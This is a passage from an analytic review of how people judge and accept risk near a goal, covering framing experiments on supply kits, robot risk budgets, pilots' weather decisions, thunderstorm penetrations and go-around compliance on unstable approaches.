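The analysis covered 1,982 decisions. Positive wording raised the odds of a yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) by about 29 percent (coefficient 0.252), but the standard error allows for anything from almost no effect to an increase of about 65 percent. Each kit or container already used raised the odds by about 36 percent (coefficient 0.311), a much firmer result. At that rate, someone equally likely to say yes or no with all eight kits in hand would say yes 90 percent of the time with one left. Participants also said yes more often in the earthquake scenario, but that difference could be due to chance. *Towards human-robot interaction*, an earlier experiment by the same group, also found effects of wording and scenario.

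A separate analysis of the same decisions suggests that the effect of wording depends on how likely a kit was to be useful. At a 50 percent chance, the fitted curves predict a yes 91 percent of the time with positive wording and 75 percent with negative wording. Below a chance of about one third, negative wording produces more yeses.

Misreading may explain part of this pattern. Some participants said afterwards that they had at first looked only at the number and had not noticed that the sentences differed. Someone who misreads a 20 percent chance of waste as a 20 percent chance of success will refuse a good prospect, and someone who misreads 80 percent the same way will accept a bad one. But misreading cannot explain the gap at 50 percent, where both sentences contain the same number.

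### Why a kit seems cheaper after several have gone

De Souza and colleagues use a reference point to explain the effect of used supplies. They suggest that participants first thought of the kits as possessions, so giving one up felt like a loss and they demanded good odds. After using a certain number, they think, participants began to see the kits as shopkeepers see stock, with each sale counting as income rather than a loss. The researchers set the reference point where participants became more likely to say yes than no, and fitted prospect theory's value function to the choices on either side.

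That makes the argument partly circular, because they inferred the reference point from the choices it is supposed to explain. Their full model correctly predicted 82 percent of the earthquake decisions and 83 percent of the rock decisions in data held back for testing. It did less well on hard choices. For earthquake decisions with odds between 40 and 60 percent, it predicted yes almost every time, so its 76 percent accuracy was no better than always guessing yes.

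The end-of-horizon effect could explain this more simply, since an unused kit is worthless once the mission ends. Participants who had used more kits were usually later in the mission, and the statistical model had no term for the time or number of questions left. Participants also had little need to save kits, because there were eight kits for ten questions, and anyone who had refused twice had a kit for every remaining question.

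Suppose a participant knows that there will be ten questions, that the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and that the aim is to deliver as many useful kits as possible. On the first question, the participant should accept any chance above about 24 percent. With one kit and three questions left, they should accept only chances above about 63 percent. The participant should therefore be more cautious when few kits are left, but less cautious when few questions are left. A model that counts only the kits used mixes these two effects.

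To separate the explanations, an experimenter could start some missions with eight kits and others with four, and tell participants exactly how many kits and questions remain. With three kits and four questions left, participants who consider only the future should demand the same odds whether they have used five kits or one. If those who have used five say yes more readily, past use itself affects their decisions. The experimenter could also let participants keep unused kits for a later mission. If they still used kits more freely towards the end, the reason could not be that leftover kits become worthless after the mission.

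Either way, these participants risked wasting a kit rather than losing a drone, so their decision is closer to the one about the robot's single canister of coolant than to the one at the flooded stretch.

### Letting the machine choose the wording

De Souza and colleagues want to use their model in a system that predicts the operator's answer and picks the wording most likely to produce the decision that operational guidelines call for. But an operator is there partly to notice when the guidelines don't fit the situation. If the system words its question to get a yes, the yes is poor evidence that the operator thought the action sensible, yet the operator remains responsible for the action. If the guidelines are enough to decide, the system could follow them openly without asking.

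Any wording of a message influences operators, whether or not the designer means it to. But a designer can choose the wording without regard to the answer they would like to hear, either by giving both figures ("60 percent useful, 40 percent wasted") or by finding out which wording leads to the fewest mistakes and using it every time.

### Progress made and progress left

At the start of segment nine, a display can read "eight segments completed" or "two segments left". The psychologists Minjung Koo and Ayelet Fishbach have studied how such descriptions affect motivation. In a charity appeal they reported on in 2008, regular donors responded better to hearing how much money was still missing, while people who had not given before responded better to hearing how much had been raised. In 2012 they proposed that people try harder when they focus on the smaller of two quantities, the progress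 made or the distance left. Near the start that is the progress made, and near the end it is the distance left. By this account, "two segments left" should motivate the robot's operator more than "eight segments completed".

This research concerns effort, gifts and purchases. Like the work on the goal gradient, it doesn't show whether people would accept a higher risk of losing something they already have.

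Displaying the supplies that remain, rather than those used, may make a shortage look more urgent and encourage the operator to abort. When a battery falls from 20 to 15 percent, it loses a quarter of its remaining charge, but a display of charge used rises only from 80 to 85 percent. By contrast, a distance display such as "two segments left" encourages the operator to finish. "Ten minutes left" is ambiguous because it can mean that the job is nearly done or that time has nearly run out. An experiment would have to vary the distance and supply displays separately and confirm that people had read them, since some operators in experiments with low-battery robots did not take in the warning at all.

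### How a risk budget works

*Risk-Aware Human-Cooperative Planning*, a research proposal from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats risk as an allowance. The operator gives the robot goals and a limit on risk. The robot plans within the limit and keeps reporting its estimate of the risk, and the operator can change the limit during the mission.

Engineers call such a limit a chance constraint. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a planner that accepts orders such as flying from one place to another within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001 percent chance of failure. It then looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies the order. To make the calculation manageable, it divides the total allowance Δ into a share δ for each step and requires that

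δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ.

This keeps the mission within its limit because the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual probabilities of failure.

The shares of the risk allowance need not be equal. Ono and colleagues imagine a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. A good driver stays well clear of the wall on the straight and passes close to it only at the corner, where doing so saves time. In a simulation from *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), equal shares left the true risk far below the allowance. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) presents a method that takes allowance from points on the path that don't need it and gives it to points that exceed theirs. A sensible plan might therefore put most of the risk in the last two segments because the ground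 there is difficult, rather than because the goal is near.

Dividing a mission's risk allowance equally among its segments makes the limit for each segment very strict on long missions. An allowance of 5 percent gives each segment 0.5 percent on a ten-segment route, but only 0.05 percent on a hundred-segment route. For this reason, Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, argue that a planner should work directly with the limit for the whole mission.

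### Carrying unused risk into the last segments

Suppose the inspection robot's owner allows a 5 percent chance of loss over ten segments, and the plan allots 0.5 percent to each. The ground is easier than expected, and the estimated risks of the first eight segments add up to about 2 percent instead of the planned 4. The remaining 3 percent would allow 1.5 percent in each of the last two segments, three times the planned rate. An observer would see the operator accept more risk as the goal approached, although the operator was only following the budget.

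The total risk is still within the owner's limit. With eight segments at 0.25 percent and two at 1.5 percent, the chance of losing the robot somewhere on the route is 4.9 percent. In *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved that a self-driving vehicle stays within its limit if it subtracts the risk of each step from the budget and makes an emergency stop when too little is left. They assumed that a stopped vehicle is safe, which would not be true of a drone in the air or a robot in rising water.

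A planner that stays within its risk limit may still gain little by using the whole allowance. Huang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trips through a junction with the risk of collision limited to 1 percent. Their planner collided in 1.0 percent of trips. A more cautious planner collided in 0.1 percent, and its average cost per trip was only about 0.6 percent higher.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) has a more extreme example, a simulated Mars landing with a 0.1 percent limit on the probability of failure. The safer of two plans fails with a probability of 0.016 percent and the riskier one with 0.574 percent, which is over the limit. Choosing between them at random, with about a 15 percent chance of taking the riskier plan, brings the overall probability to exactly 0.1 percent. This makes failure six times as likely as under the safer plan and lowers the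 expected cost by about 0.1 percent. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the value of the lander, which a limit on probability doesn't take into account.

*When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?* (2026), a study of satellite data links, by contrast treats an unused risk budget as waste. That makes sense where more risk reliably brings more capacity and a failure only drops a connection. The inspection robot's operator, however, gains nothing from taking a 1.5 percent risk if a safer path also reaches the end.

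Carrying over the unused 3 percent is easier to justify if the mission would otherwise fail. The operator also needs good reason to believe that the early segments really were safer than planned. The robot's survival is weak evidence of this, since it would survive eight segments 96 percent of the time at a risk of 0.5 percent each, and 98 percent of the time at 0.25 percent. The same people should also bear the risk throughout. If a drone's last two segments pass over a village, the villagers face three times the planned risk and do not benefit from the lower risk on the earlier segments.

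### Whether danger already survived should count

An operator who carries over unused risk still counts the risk already taken, while one who starts again with a full allowance after each danger does not. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a racetrack that has two sharp bends and a 10 percent limit on the chance of a crash. The driver takes the first bend at 100 mph, with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and plans to take the second at a safe 70. After surviving the first, the driver replans with a new 10 percent allowance and takes the second at 90 mph, again with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The total risk is 19 percent. If the inspection robot's operator took a new 5 percent risk in every segment, the robot would have a 40 percent chance of being lost on the route.

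Counting past danger also has awkward results. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, examine an example by Haviv in which a system should spend no more than 12.5 percent of its time in bad states on average. The system has a 50 percent chance of entering a branch where it will spend 20 percent of its time in bad states, whatever anyone does. On the other branch, someone must choose between earning $10 a step and earning $20 a step with 10 percent of the time in bad states. The $20 option is within the limit for a person who starts at that choice, but not for a person who started earlier, because the average over both branches would be 15 percent.

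Chong and colleagues show that the original limit is equivalent to a stricter limit of 5 percent at the point of choice, as if the system had used part of the allowance on the way. They also take seriously the objection that the bad branch can no longer happen and so should not restrict the choice.

The inspection robot's operator can face the same puzzle. Suppose the first eight segments were dangerous and used 4.8 percentage points of the 5 percent risk allowance. The rest of the route carries a 1 percent risk, so the operator must abort. Another operator, whose robot arrived at segment nine by truck with its allowance untouched, may continue. Yet both robots have the same prospects, and continuing is worth 297 units on average, compared with 200 for aborting.

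An operator deciding only what to do next should ignore the danger a robot has already survived, just as they should ignore effort already spent. But an owner who wants to lose no more than five robots in a hundred missions has to count that danger, because the target includes robots lost early in a mission. The operator therefore needs to know whether the limit is meant to guide the next decision or to cap losses over whole missions.

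Wang and Gros propose a rule that allows new plans during a mission without resetting the risk allowance. Each new plan must be about as safe from the current position onward as the plan it replaces, unless the original plan left a margin below the risk limit. Suppose the old plan put a 0.5 percent risk in each of the last two segments and left almost no margin. The new plan can then put about 1 percent in the two together, however easy the earlier ground turned out to be. An operator following this rule would not accept three times the planned risk near the goal.

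### Putting the total risk on the display

With the overheating motor, a display of the risk per segment shows 10 percent throughout the route, while a display of the risk over the rest of the route shows 57 percent with eight segments left and 19 percent with two. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, review evidence that people find it hard to convert one figure into the other and tend to underestimate how much small risks add up.

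An operator who mistook the 10 percent risk per segment for the total risk, and whose threshold was one third, would continue with either eight or two segments left, which would be a mistake only with eight. This error makes people too bold far from the goal, so correcting it should make them abort more often early in the mission. Early and late decisions may differ more among operators who see an accurate total than among those who see only the risk per segment.

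Parmar and Thomas tested a display of total risk with 324 students. On each trial, participants saw weather radar images and a planned flight path, and judged whether the path would stay at least 20 nautical miles from dangerous storms for the next 45 minutes. On some trials they chose between two paths. One group had only the radar, while the other three also saw the probability that the path would come too close to a storm at least once. The accuracy of this probability differed among these three groups. Everyone had 20 practice trials with feedback, then followed ten new storms, each through four successive stretches of flight.

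Participants also rated their confidence in each decision. Parmar and Thomas scored these ratings with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

| Risk figure on the display | Score of the figure itself | Participants' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.24 |
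| Low accuracy | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Moderate accuracy | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| High accuracy | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With radar alone, people did little better than chance. They improved as the figure became more accurate, and became more conservative about which paths they called safe. But they never did as well as the figure, so they could have done better by relying on it more. The low-accuracy figure, which was about as accurate as forecasters could achieve at the time, helped only slightly.

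In every group, decisions became less accurate over the four stretches of the same storm. Parmar and Thomas suggest this happened because participants saw the storm's earlier movement only before the first stretch and got no feedback until after the fourth. Participants at the end of a flight were working from older information, which could affect how they judged risk even if their attitude to it hadn't changed.

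These students had no destination to reach and faced no penalty for rejecting a safe path, so the experiment measured how well they judged risk rather than how much they would accept. Parmar's (2020) thesis on the same experiment, *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, also reports results from a small group of pilots, but only two of them worked without the risk figure.

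The figure also covered a fixed 45 minutes rather than the rest of the flight. In steady conditions, a pilot three hours from the destination and a pilot one hour away would see the same number, although the first would be exposed to the danger for three times as long. A figure for the whole remaining flight would fall as the pilot neared the destination.

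## Pilots who continue into bad weather near their destination

In records of real flights, pilots continue into bad weather more often near the destination. But pilots close to an airport differ from those further out in how much of the flight remains, what they can see, where they can turn and which aircraft they are following. Simulator experiments control more of these differences, and their results conflict.

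### Visual flights into cloud in Australia

Pilots flying under visual rules must stay clear of cloud and see well enough to steer by the view outside. Batt and O'Hare (2005), in *General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather*, studied 491 Australian accident and incident reports in which pilots of small aircraft met bad weather on such flights. In 280 of them, the pilot flew into cloud or poor visibility. In 60, the pilot made a precautionary landing, typically in a paddock or on a road. In the other 151, the pilot avoided the weather in some other way, such as turning back. When flying into cloud led to an accident, somebody died in 76 percent of cases.

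For 191 of the flights, Batt and O'Hare could work out how much of the route the pilot had completed:

| What the pilot did | Flights | Average share of route completed | Share of events in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew into cloud or poor visibility | 123 | 58% | 66% |
| Made a precautionary landing | 19 | 64% | 74% |
| Avoided the weather in another way | 49 | 42% | 45% |

The last fifth of the route accounted for 27.6 percent of the flights into cloud, compared with 12.2 percent for the second fifth. Pilots who avoided the weather did so most often in the first fifth. Batt and O'Hare interpret this as an increasing tendency to continue as pilots near their goal, and suggest sunk cost as a reason.

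Their measurements in kilometres give that reason little support. Pilots who flew into cloud had not covered significantly more distance than pilots who avoided it. The distance left showed more sign of a difference and was greatest for pilots who avoided the weather, but no two groups differed significantly when compared directly.

A pilot past the halfway point is closer to the destination than to the departure airport. If those are the only two places to land, and the weather is equally bad in both directions, the pilot has a practical reason to go on. Batt and O'Hare regard the halfway point as purely psychological because it may be 5 miles into one flight and 500 miles into another, but the practical reason applies to flights of any length.

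The recorded positions may mislead as well. Suppose two pilots notice the cloud thickening when they are 45 percent of the way to their destinations. One turns back at once, so the report places the event at 45 percent. The other continues and enters cloud at 60 percent. The second event is nearer the destination because the pilot continued, so we can't infer from its position whether nearness made the pilot continue.

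Another difficulty is that cautious pilots who turn back early are no longer flying later in the route. Suppose half of all pilots always turn back at the first bad weather, while the other half always fly on and come through safely. If each fifth of the route brings a 30 percent chance of bad weather, 59 percent of encounters in the second fifth end in flight into cloud, and 81 percent in the last fifth, even though no pilot has become bolder. The Australian figures are very similar. Excluding precautionary landings, pilots flew into cloud in 15 of 25 cases in the second fifth (60 percent) and in 34 of 42 in the last (81 percent).

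The number of flights into cloud more than doubled, from 15 to 34. Drop-out does not explain this increase, since the bold pilots in the example enter cloud equally often in every fifth of the flight. But real pilots may meet more bad weather late in a flight. They can see the weather at the departure airport before they take off, but must rely on a forecast for the destination, which may be hours old. Some also leave despite a bad forecast. In *Deficient aeronautical decision-making contributions to fatal general aviation accidents*, Boyd and Scharf found this error in 56 percent of the accidents they attributed to poor decisions about the flying environment. A pilot who leaves for an airport with low cloud forecast may well meet it late in the flight, but accepted the risk before takeoff.

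The risk of continuing also depends on how much bad weather lies ahead. The median flight in the Australian study was about 350 kilometres long. If cloud covers the rest of such a route, a pilot flying at 100 knots has about 80 minutes of cloud left after completing 30 percent of the route, and about 11 minutes left after completing 90 percent.

Pilots who continue may also be left with worse alternatives. A pilot who could have turned back earlier may later have to choose between flying on and making a precautionary landing in a field. Aircraft were damaged in 29 percent of precautionary landings and 17 percent of flights into cloud. None of the precautionary landings was fatal, but 12 percent of the flights into cloud were. Batt and O'Hare suggest that pilots may think mainly about the prospect of damage and fly on in the hope of avoiding it. This would be another case of gambling to escape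 a loss, as in O'Hare and Smitheram's framing experiment, but it depends on the options that remain, not on how close the destination is.

### Airliners and storms at Dallas–Fort Worth

Airline crews have weather radar and can fly in cloud, so their main concern is thunderstorms inside the cloud. *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) compared radar images of storms with the tracks of aircraft arriving at two Dallas–Fort Worth airports during 63 hours on nine days in 1997. In 1,952 encounters with storms, aircraft flew through the storm 1,310 times and went around it 642 times. Within 20 to 30 kilometres of the airport, they nearly always flew through.

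The difference also holds for strong storms. Controllers' rule of thumb is that pilots avoid storms of level 3 or above on a six-level intensity scale. Within 25 kilometres of the airport, crews flew through 266 of the 297 such storms they met (90 percent), compared with 157 of 611 (26 percent) further out. Storm strength predicted crews' choices well far from the airport, but Rhoda and Pawlak found no weather measure that predicted them close to it. Crews did have limits. According to the traffic managers' log for 19 May, they refused approaches when there were wind alerts for all the runways.

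Drop-out is less of a problem here than in the Australian reports, because a crew that goes around one storm usually carries on to the airport and may meet another. Shorter exposure also explains less, because Rhoda and Pawlak counted each storm separately. Crossing one storm is like crossing the robot's flooded stretch, where clear ground beyond the water adds no danger. A crew further out may expect more storms before landing, but those don't make the storm directly ahead more dangerous.

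Much of the difference seems to come from following other aircraft. Rhoda and Pawlak defined a leader as an aircraft whose route no other had used for at least ten minutes. Within 25 kilometres of the airport, leaders flew through 22 of the 51 heavy storms they met (43 percent), while followers flew through more than 90 percent. Most of the aircraft that met heavy storms within that distance were followers. But leaders were also more willing to fly through heavy storms near the airport. Further out, they flew through only about 23 percent, a figure calculated by subtracting the nearby cases from the totals.

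A crew following another aircraft has some reason for confidence, since the first aircraft's safe passage is evidence about the storm. Crews near the runway share a radio frequency and can hear others report a rough ride. Controllers also pass on alerts about wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, so a crew that hears no alert may reasonably think the approach is safer. Both kinds of information can lower the risk a crew perceives without changing its attitude to risk, but they can also be out of date. Rhoda and Pawlak warn that wind shear can strengthen in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next.

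Going around a storm also adds more distance near the runway. Crews that deviated within 25 kilometres flew much longer paths on average than those that went through, while deviations further out added very little. Turning away can even be more dangerous than continuing. On several occasions, severe weather filled the usual escape routes before landings stopped, and several of the first aircraft to break off their approaches turned abruptly into very heavy rain, wind shear and even microbursts (violent downdraughts). A crew with such weather on either side has good reason to accept more risk straight ahead, just as the robot's operator does when the way back is dangerous.

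Rhoda and Pawlak tested one explanation, that crews flew into storms by mistake because they were busy and had poor radar information. Crews that have to make several turns before landing are busier, and their radar gives a poorer picture while the aircraft banks, so they should have flown into storms more often than crews flying straight in. Crews with turns to make flew through 67 of 79 heavy storms near the airport (85 percent), while crews flying straight in flew through 14 of 16 (88 percent). This is some evidence against the explanation, but with so few straight approaches and such high rates in both groups, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

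What crews can see appears to affect whether they avoid a storm. Crews avoided 60 percent of storms with frequent lightning by day but only 31 percent at night. Rhoda and Pawlak had expected any difference to go the other way, because lightning should be easier to see in the dark. They suggest that crews judge storms by the shape of the cloud in daylight, although the night storms may also have differed in ways the lightning counts did not capture.

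Motive may also matter, even far from the airport. More than 25 kilometres out, crews that had already flown at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled flew through 14 of 36 heavy storms (39 percent), compared with 31 of 175 (18 percent) for other crews. Late crews may have been more eager to arrive or lower on fuel. But storms may have caused their delays, in which case they could have been flying on days or routes where storms were harder to avoid.

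### The same storms from above Memphis

Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002), in *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace Above Memphis, Tennessee*, compared aircraft landing at Memphis with aircraft passing high overhead on the same six stormy days. The 728 arriving aircraft appeared to fly through rain of level 2 or above 414 times and went around storms 444 times. On a flat radar map, the 1,187 passing aircraft appeared to fly through such rain 369 times. When Rhoda and colleagues took height into account, they found that most of these aircraft had been above the rain, with only six cases of a passing aircraft entering level 2 rain and none involving stronger rain.

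The two sets of crews differed in much more than their distance from a destination. Crews overhead could pass above many storms and often avoid others by turning 10 or 20 degrees. They were less busy and could tilt their radar to examine a storm at different heights. An arriving crew that turned away could lose its place in the landing queue and have to pass the same storms again, and in extreme cases might have fuel for only one approach. Rhoda and colleagues also note from their earlier work that nearly all crews on an approach stay on course until at least one deviates. If each crew waits for another to turn first, a line of aircraft can continue into a strengthening storm even if no crew is especially bold.

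### Light aircraft near extreme thunderstorms

The US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots to stay at least 20 nautical miles from extreme thunderstorms. Boyd (2017), in *In-Flight Decision-Making by General Aviation Pilots Operating in Areas of Extreme Thunderstorms*, used flight-tracking and weather data to check whether pilots of light aircraft followed this advice. To allow for radar images that were several minutes old, Boyd counted aircraft as too close only if they came within 10 miles en route or 14 miles when landing. By this measure, 77 of 112 aircraft en route (69 percent) and 42 of the 45 that landed (93 percent) came too close. Boyd connects the higher figure for landings with earlier findings that pilots are more likely to complete a flight once they are past its midpoint.

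The gap between 93 and 69 percent is smaller than it looks. A storm 12 miles away counted as too close for a pilot who was landing but not for one en route. The 93 percent also leaves out nine pilots who were heading for an airport near a storm and diverted to another. If they are included, 42 of 54 pilots, or 78 percent, landed too close to a storm. With so few flights, the difference between 78 and 69 percent could easily be due to chance.

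Boyd also scored each flight's risk by whether it was too close to the storm, whether it was downwind of it and how much clear air surrounded the aircraft. More than 40 percent of landings were in the highest risk category, compared with a fifth of flights en route. Again, the landings exclude pilots who diverted. Those who landed also had to reach a fixed point, while pilots en route could fly around a storm and still arrive at the same airport.

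Many of these pilots may not have known how much risk they were taking. Boyd reports that pilots of light aircraft often believe they are safe as long as they can see they are clear of the storm, although dangerous turbulence can occur more than 20 miles away. The tracking data did not show which pilots had a weather display on board, or whether they understood it.

### Early and late weather in the simulator

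In a simulator, the experimenter decides who meets bad weather and where, so cautious pilots cannot drop out before the test begins. In *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002), pilots flew a simulated cross-country flight on which the weather became too poor for visual flight either early or later on. Pilots who met the weather early flew longer into it before diverting than those who met it later, the opposite of what we would expect if past effort or a nearby goal made pilots bolder. The early group also gave more optimistic estimates of the conditions. Pilots with more flying experience turned away sooner.

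Wiegmann and colleagues conclude that pilots fly into bad weather at least partly because they fail to recognise it, rather than because they become more willing to take risks as they invest more time and effort. They suggest two reasons why bad weather might be harder to judge early in a flight, which Saxton (2008) summarises in *The Influence of Motivation and Investment*. Early on, the forecast is still recent, so a pilot who finds worse weather than forecast may look around for a while to resolve the contradiction. Later, the pilot can dismiss the forecast as out of date. A change is also easier to notice after a long period of steady weather, because the pilot has a clearer basis for comparison.

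The result counts against a strong effect of nearness but does not rule out a smaller one. Pilots who met the weather later had flown further and had less far to go, so the experiment could not separate the effect of effort already spent from that of being close to the destination. Turning back would also have taken them longer. How long pilots fly into bad weather also does not measure how much risk they will accept. A pilot who has just left a safe airport can fly on for ten minutes to look at the weather and still turn back easily, but may be unwilling to fly the whole route in cloud.

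A companion study, Wiegmann and Goh's *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (2000), kept the distance constant. All 32 pilots, from a university training programme, met the bad weather about 45 minutes into a one-hour flight. Visibility fell from 5 miles to 2 and the cloud base from 5,000 feet to 1,500. Pilots had five minutes to decide whether to divert. The screen then went blank, and they described the weather they had perceived. The best predictors of whether pilots continued were how accurately they had estimated visibility, how they rated their own skill and judgment, and how often they said they took risks.

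Pilots at the same distance from the goal can therefore differ in both perception and attitude. The study cannot show whether perception or attitude changes as pilots near the destination, because every pilot met the weather at the same point. Pilots also estimated the visibility after deciding whether to continue, so some who continued may have remembered the weather as better than it had looked.

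### A bonus for arriving

Saxton added money to the comparison of early and late weather. Forty pilots, all qualified to fly on instruments, made a simulated visual flight of about 42 minutes from Daytona Beach to Gainesville, Florida, carrying a liver for a patient. The weather began to deteriorate after either 12 or 30 minutes. All the pilots received $25, and half were promised another $20 if they reached Gainesville. A radio failure prevented them from asking controllers for permission to switch to instrument flight. Saxton measured how long they flew into the weather before diverting or landing, up to a maximum of 15 minutes. The averages, with ten pilots in each group, were:

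| | Weather after 12 minutes | Weather after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for arriving | 12.8 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| No bonus | 7.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

Pilots who were offered a bonus and met bad weather late in the flight continued for the shortest time, although Saxton had expected them to continue longest. The bonus made a significant difference only when the weather came early.

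This is weak support for the view that early bad weather is harder to recognise. Saxton suggests that pilots stayed anchored to the forecast when the weather changed early. If so, pilots without a bonus should also have flown farther into early weather than into late weather, but they flew slightly less far. Perhaps the bonus encouraged pilots to interpret an ambiguous sky optimistically, which was easier while the forecast was still recent. Saxton's questionnaire could not test this, because it asked about decisions on other, hypothetical flights rather than how bad the weather had seemed on this one.

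The two groups also faced different weather. At first, visibility fell to 3 miles and broken cloud appeared at 5,000 feet, conditions in which visual flight can still be legal. Rain began when the pilot passed over the town of Palatka, and the cloud base fell to 1,500 feet when the pilot was 10 miles from Gainesville. On the planned timetable, pilots with early weather would reach neither place within the 15 minutes that counted, while those with late weather could meet both rain and low cloud within minutes. Pilots with late weather may have turned away sooner because their weather soon got worse.

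The time limit may have added to the difference. On a 42-minute flight, a pilot who met the weather after 30 minutes had only about 12 minutes left. A pilot who continued from there and landed on schedule would score 12 minutes, while one who met it early and kept going would score the full 15. This could explain at most about half of the nearly six-minute gap between the two groups with a bonus.

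As in the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, the closer pilots were to the destination, the farther they had flown and the longer the journey home would be. Saxton also acknowledges that many of the pilots may have known the route, and that the flat land let them descend to about 1,500 feet and continue below the cloud. Some pilots who appeared to ignore the weather may simply have found a workable way through it.

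### Longer flights along a coast and over mountains

A more recent simulator experiment partly supported the idea that pilots become more willing to continue the further they have flown. Thirty-six licensed pilots each made two flights. On one, the weather deteriorated along a coast, where a pilot might try to stay below the cloud by flying lower and lower. On the other, cloud built up beneath the aircraft as it crossed a mountain range. Pilots broke the visual flight rules on 42 percent of the flights. Flying further beforehand made them more likely to continue, but only on the coastal flight.

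This is evidence of sunk effort only if pilots who had flown further had the same distance left, weather and nearest safe place to land as those who had flown less. If a longer first leg also left pilots further from home, continuing could have been the better choice for that reason alone.

After each decision, the pilots completed measures of how they perceived the risks and how willing they were to take them. Those who continued perceived the risks differently from those who stopped, and tolerated more risk. The experimenters think that risk tolerance can grow with the time invested in a flight. That is possible, but this difference could equally reflect lasting differences in character. More direct evidence would be higher tolerance among pilots who had been flying longer, preferably measured before they decided whether to continue.

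The pilots who continued tended to be more active and better qualified, whereas in the 2002 experiment experienced pilots turned away sooner. Experience may help pilots recognise bad weather early but also make them more confident that they can cope with it, and which effect is stronger could depend on the flight. Well-qualified pilots may also have a better chance of getting through, so some of their apparent boldness could be a correct estimate of the odds.

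### How the experiments could all be right

The findings may conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. Wiegmann and colleagues measured how long pilots flew into the weather, as did Saxton, while the coastal experiment examined whether pilots continued. These measures can give opposite results. Suppose pilots take 8 minutes to recognise bad weather early in a flight but only 3 minutes to recognise it late. After recognising it, 20 percent of the early group and 40 percent of the late group carry on, and the experimenter stops timing them at 15 minutes. The early group then averages 9.4 minutes in the weather and the late group 7.8. The early group would appear more willing to continue, although pilots in the late group were twice as likely to continue knowingly.

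The type of weather could matter for a similar reason. A pilot forced lower and lower along a coast can hardly fail to notice the weather worsening, so any difference in pilots' willingness to continue can show in their decisions. In haze that thickens gradually, pilots may differ mainly in how soon they notice it. This might explain why distance flown had an effect on the coastal flight, but not why it had none over the mountains, where cloud filling in below should also be easy to see. Pilots there may have been more concerned about finding a gap to descend through than about how far they had come.

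Differences between the pilots could also explain Saxton's results. Each group had only ten pilots, so a few unusually determined people could change an average by several minutes. The groups' average experience with advanced aircraft also ranged from 30 hours, among pilots who had a bonus and met bad weather late in the flight, to 86 hours, among those who met it late but had no bonus. Saxton adjusted for this statistically, but this is less reliable than starting with similar groups.

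The disagreement over perception would be fairly easy to test. An experimenter could again compare pilots who meet bad weather early in a flight with pilots who meet it late, keeping the weather and the distance to a safe airport the same. Half of each group would be told the exact visibility and cloud base as soon as conditions change. If early pilots fly further into the weather because they misjudge it, accurate figures should make them turn back sooner. If late pilots with the same figures are then more willing to continue than early pilots, misjudgment in the early group was hiding an effect of progress.

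## Abort limits set in advance, and landings that should have been abandoned

If a nearby goal distorts an operator's judgment, one remedy is to set the abort limit while the goal is still far off. The inspection robot's operator could decide at launch to abort whenever the stated chance of loss over the rest of the route exceeds 33 percent. The limit stays at 33 percent even if the finished inspection later becomes the operator's reference point and the risk they feel willing to accept rises from 19 to 38 percent. A limit on an instrument reading, such as motor temperature, also guards against a mistaken belief about the risk because the operator can apply it without estimating anything, but it works only if the operator notices the reading.

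A person who sets an abort limit in advance is not yet influenced by a nearby goal, but also knows less about the conditions the machine will meet. Airlines accept this trade-off on every landing, and their rule about stabilised approaches provides most of the evidence on whether people keep to a limit when they are near the goal.

### The stabilised approach

Flying magazine lists the usual criteria for a stabilized approach. The aircraft must be on the correct path and need only small changes of heading and pitch to stay there. Its speed must be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and it must not descend faster than 1,000 feet per minute. The wheels and flaps must be set for landing, the engine power must suit that setting, and the crew must have finished its briefings and checklists.

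The crew has to meet all of these criteria by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach becomes unstable below that height, the crew must go around immediately (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). At the fastest permitted descent, the aircraft is one minute from the ground at 1,000 feet and 30 seconds from it at 500 feet. The Boeing 737 that overran the runway at Burbank was far outside the limits for speed and descent when it passed 1,000 feet.

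### How often crews go around

Crews seldom obey the rule. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) put compliance at about 3 percent. They report that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, so out of 10,000 approaches, 350 to 400 would be unstable and crews would go around in about a dozen of those. The 34 airline managers who estimated the industry's compliance rate put it much too high, at 20 percent on average.

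Newer figures are only slightly better. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) reports that crews abandon fewer than 5 percent of unstable approaches, and 18 percent of those the team classes as "egregious". The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) reports that the number of landings from unstable approaches has increased.

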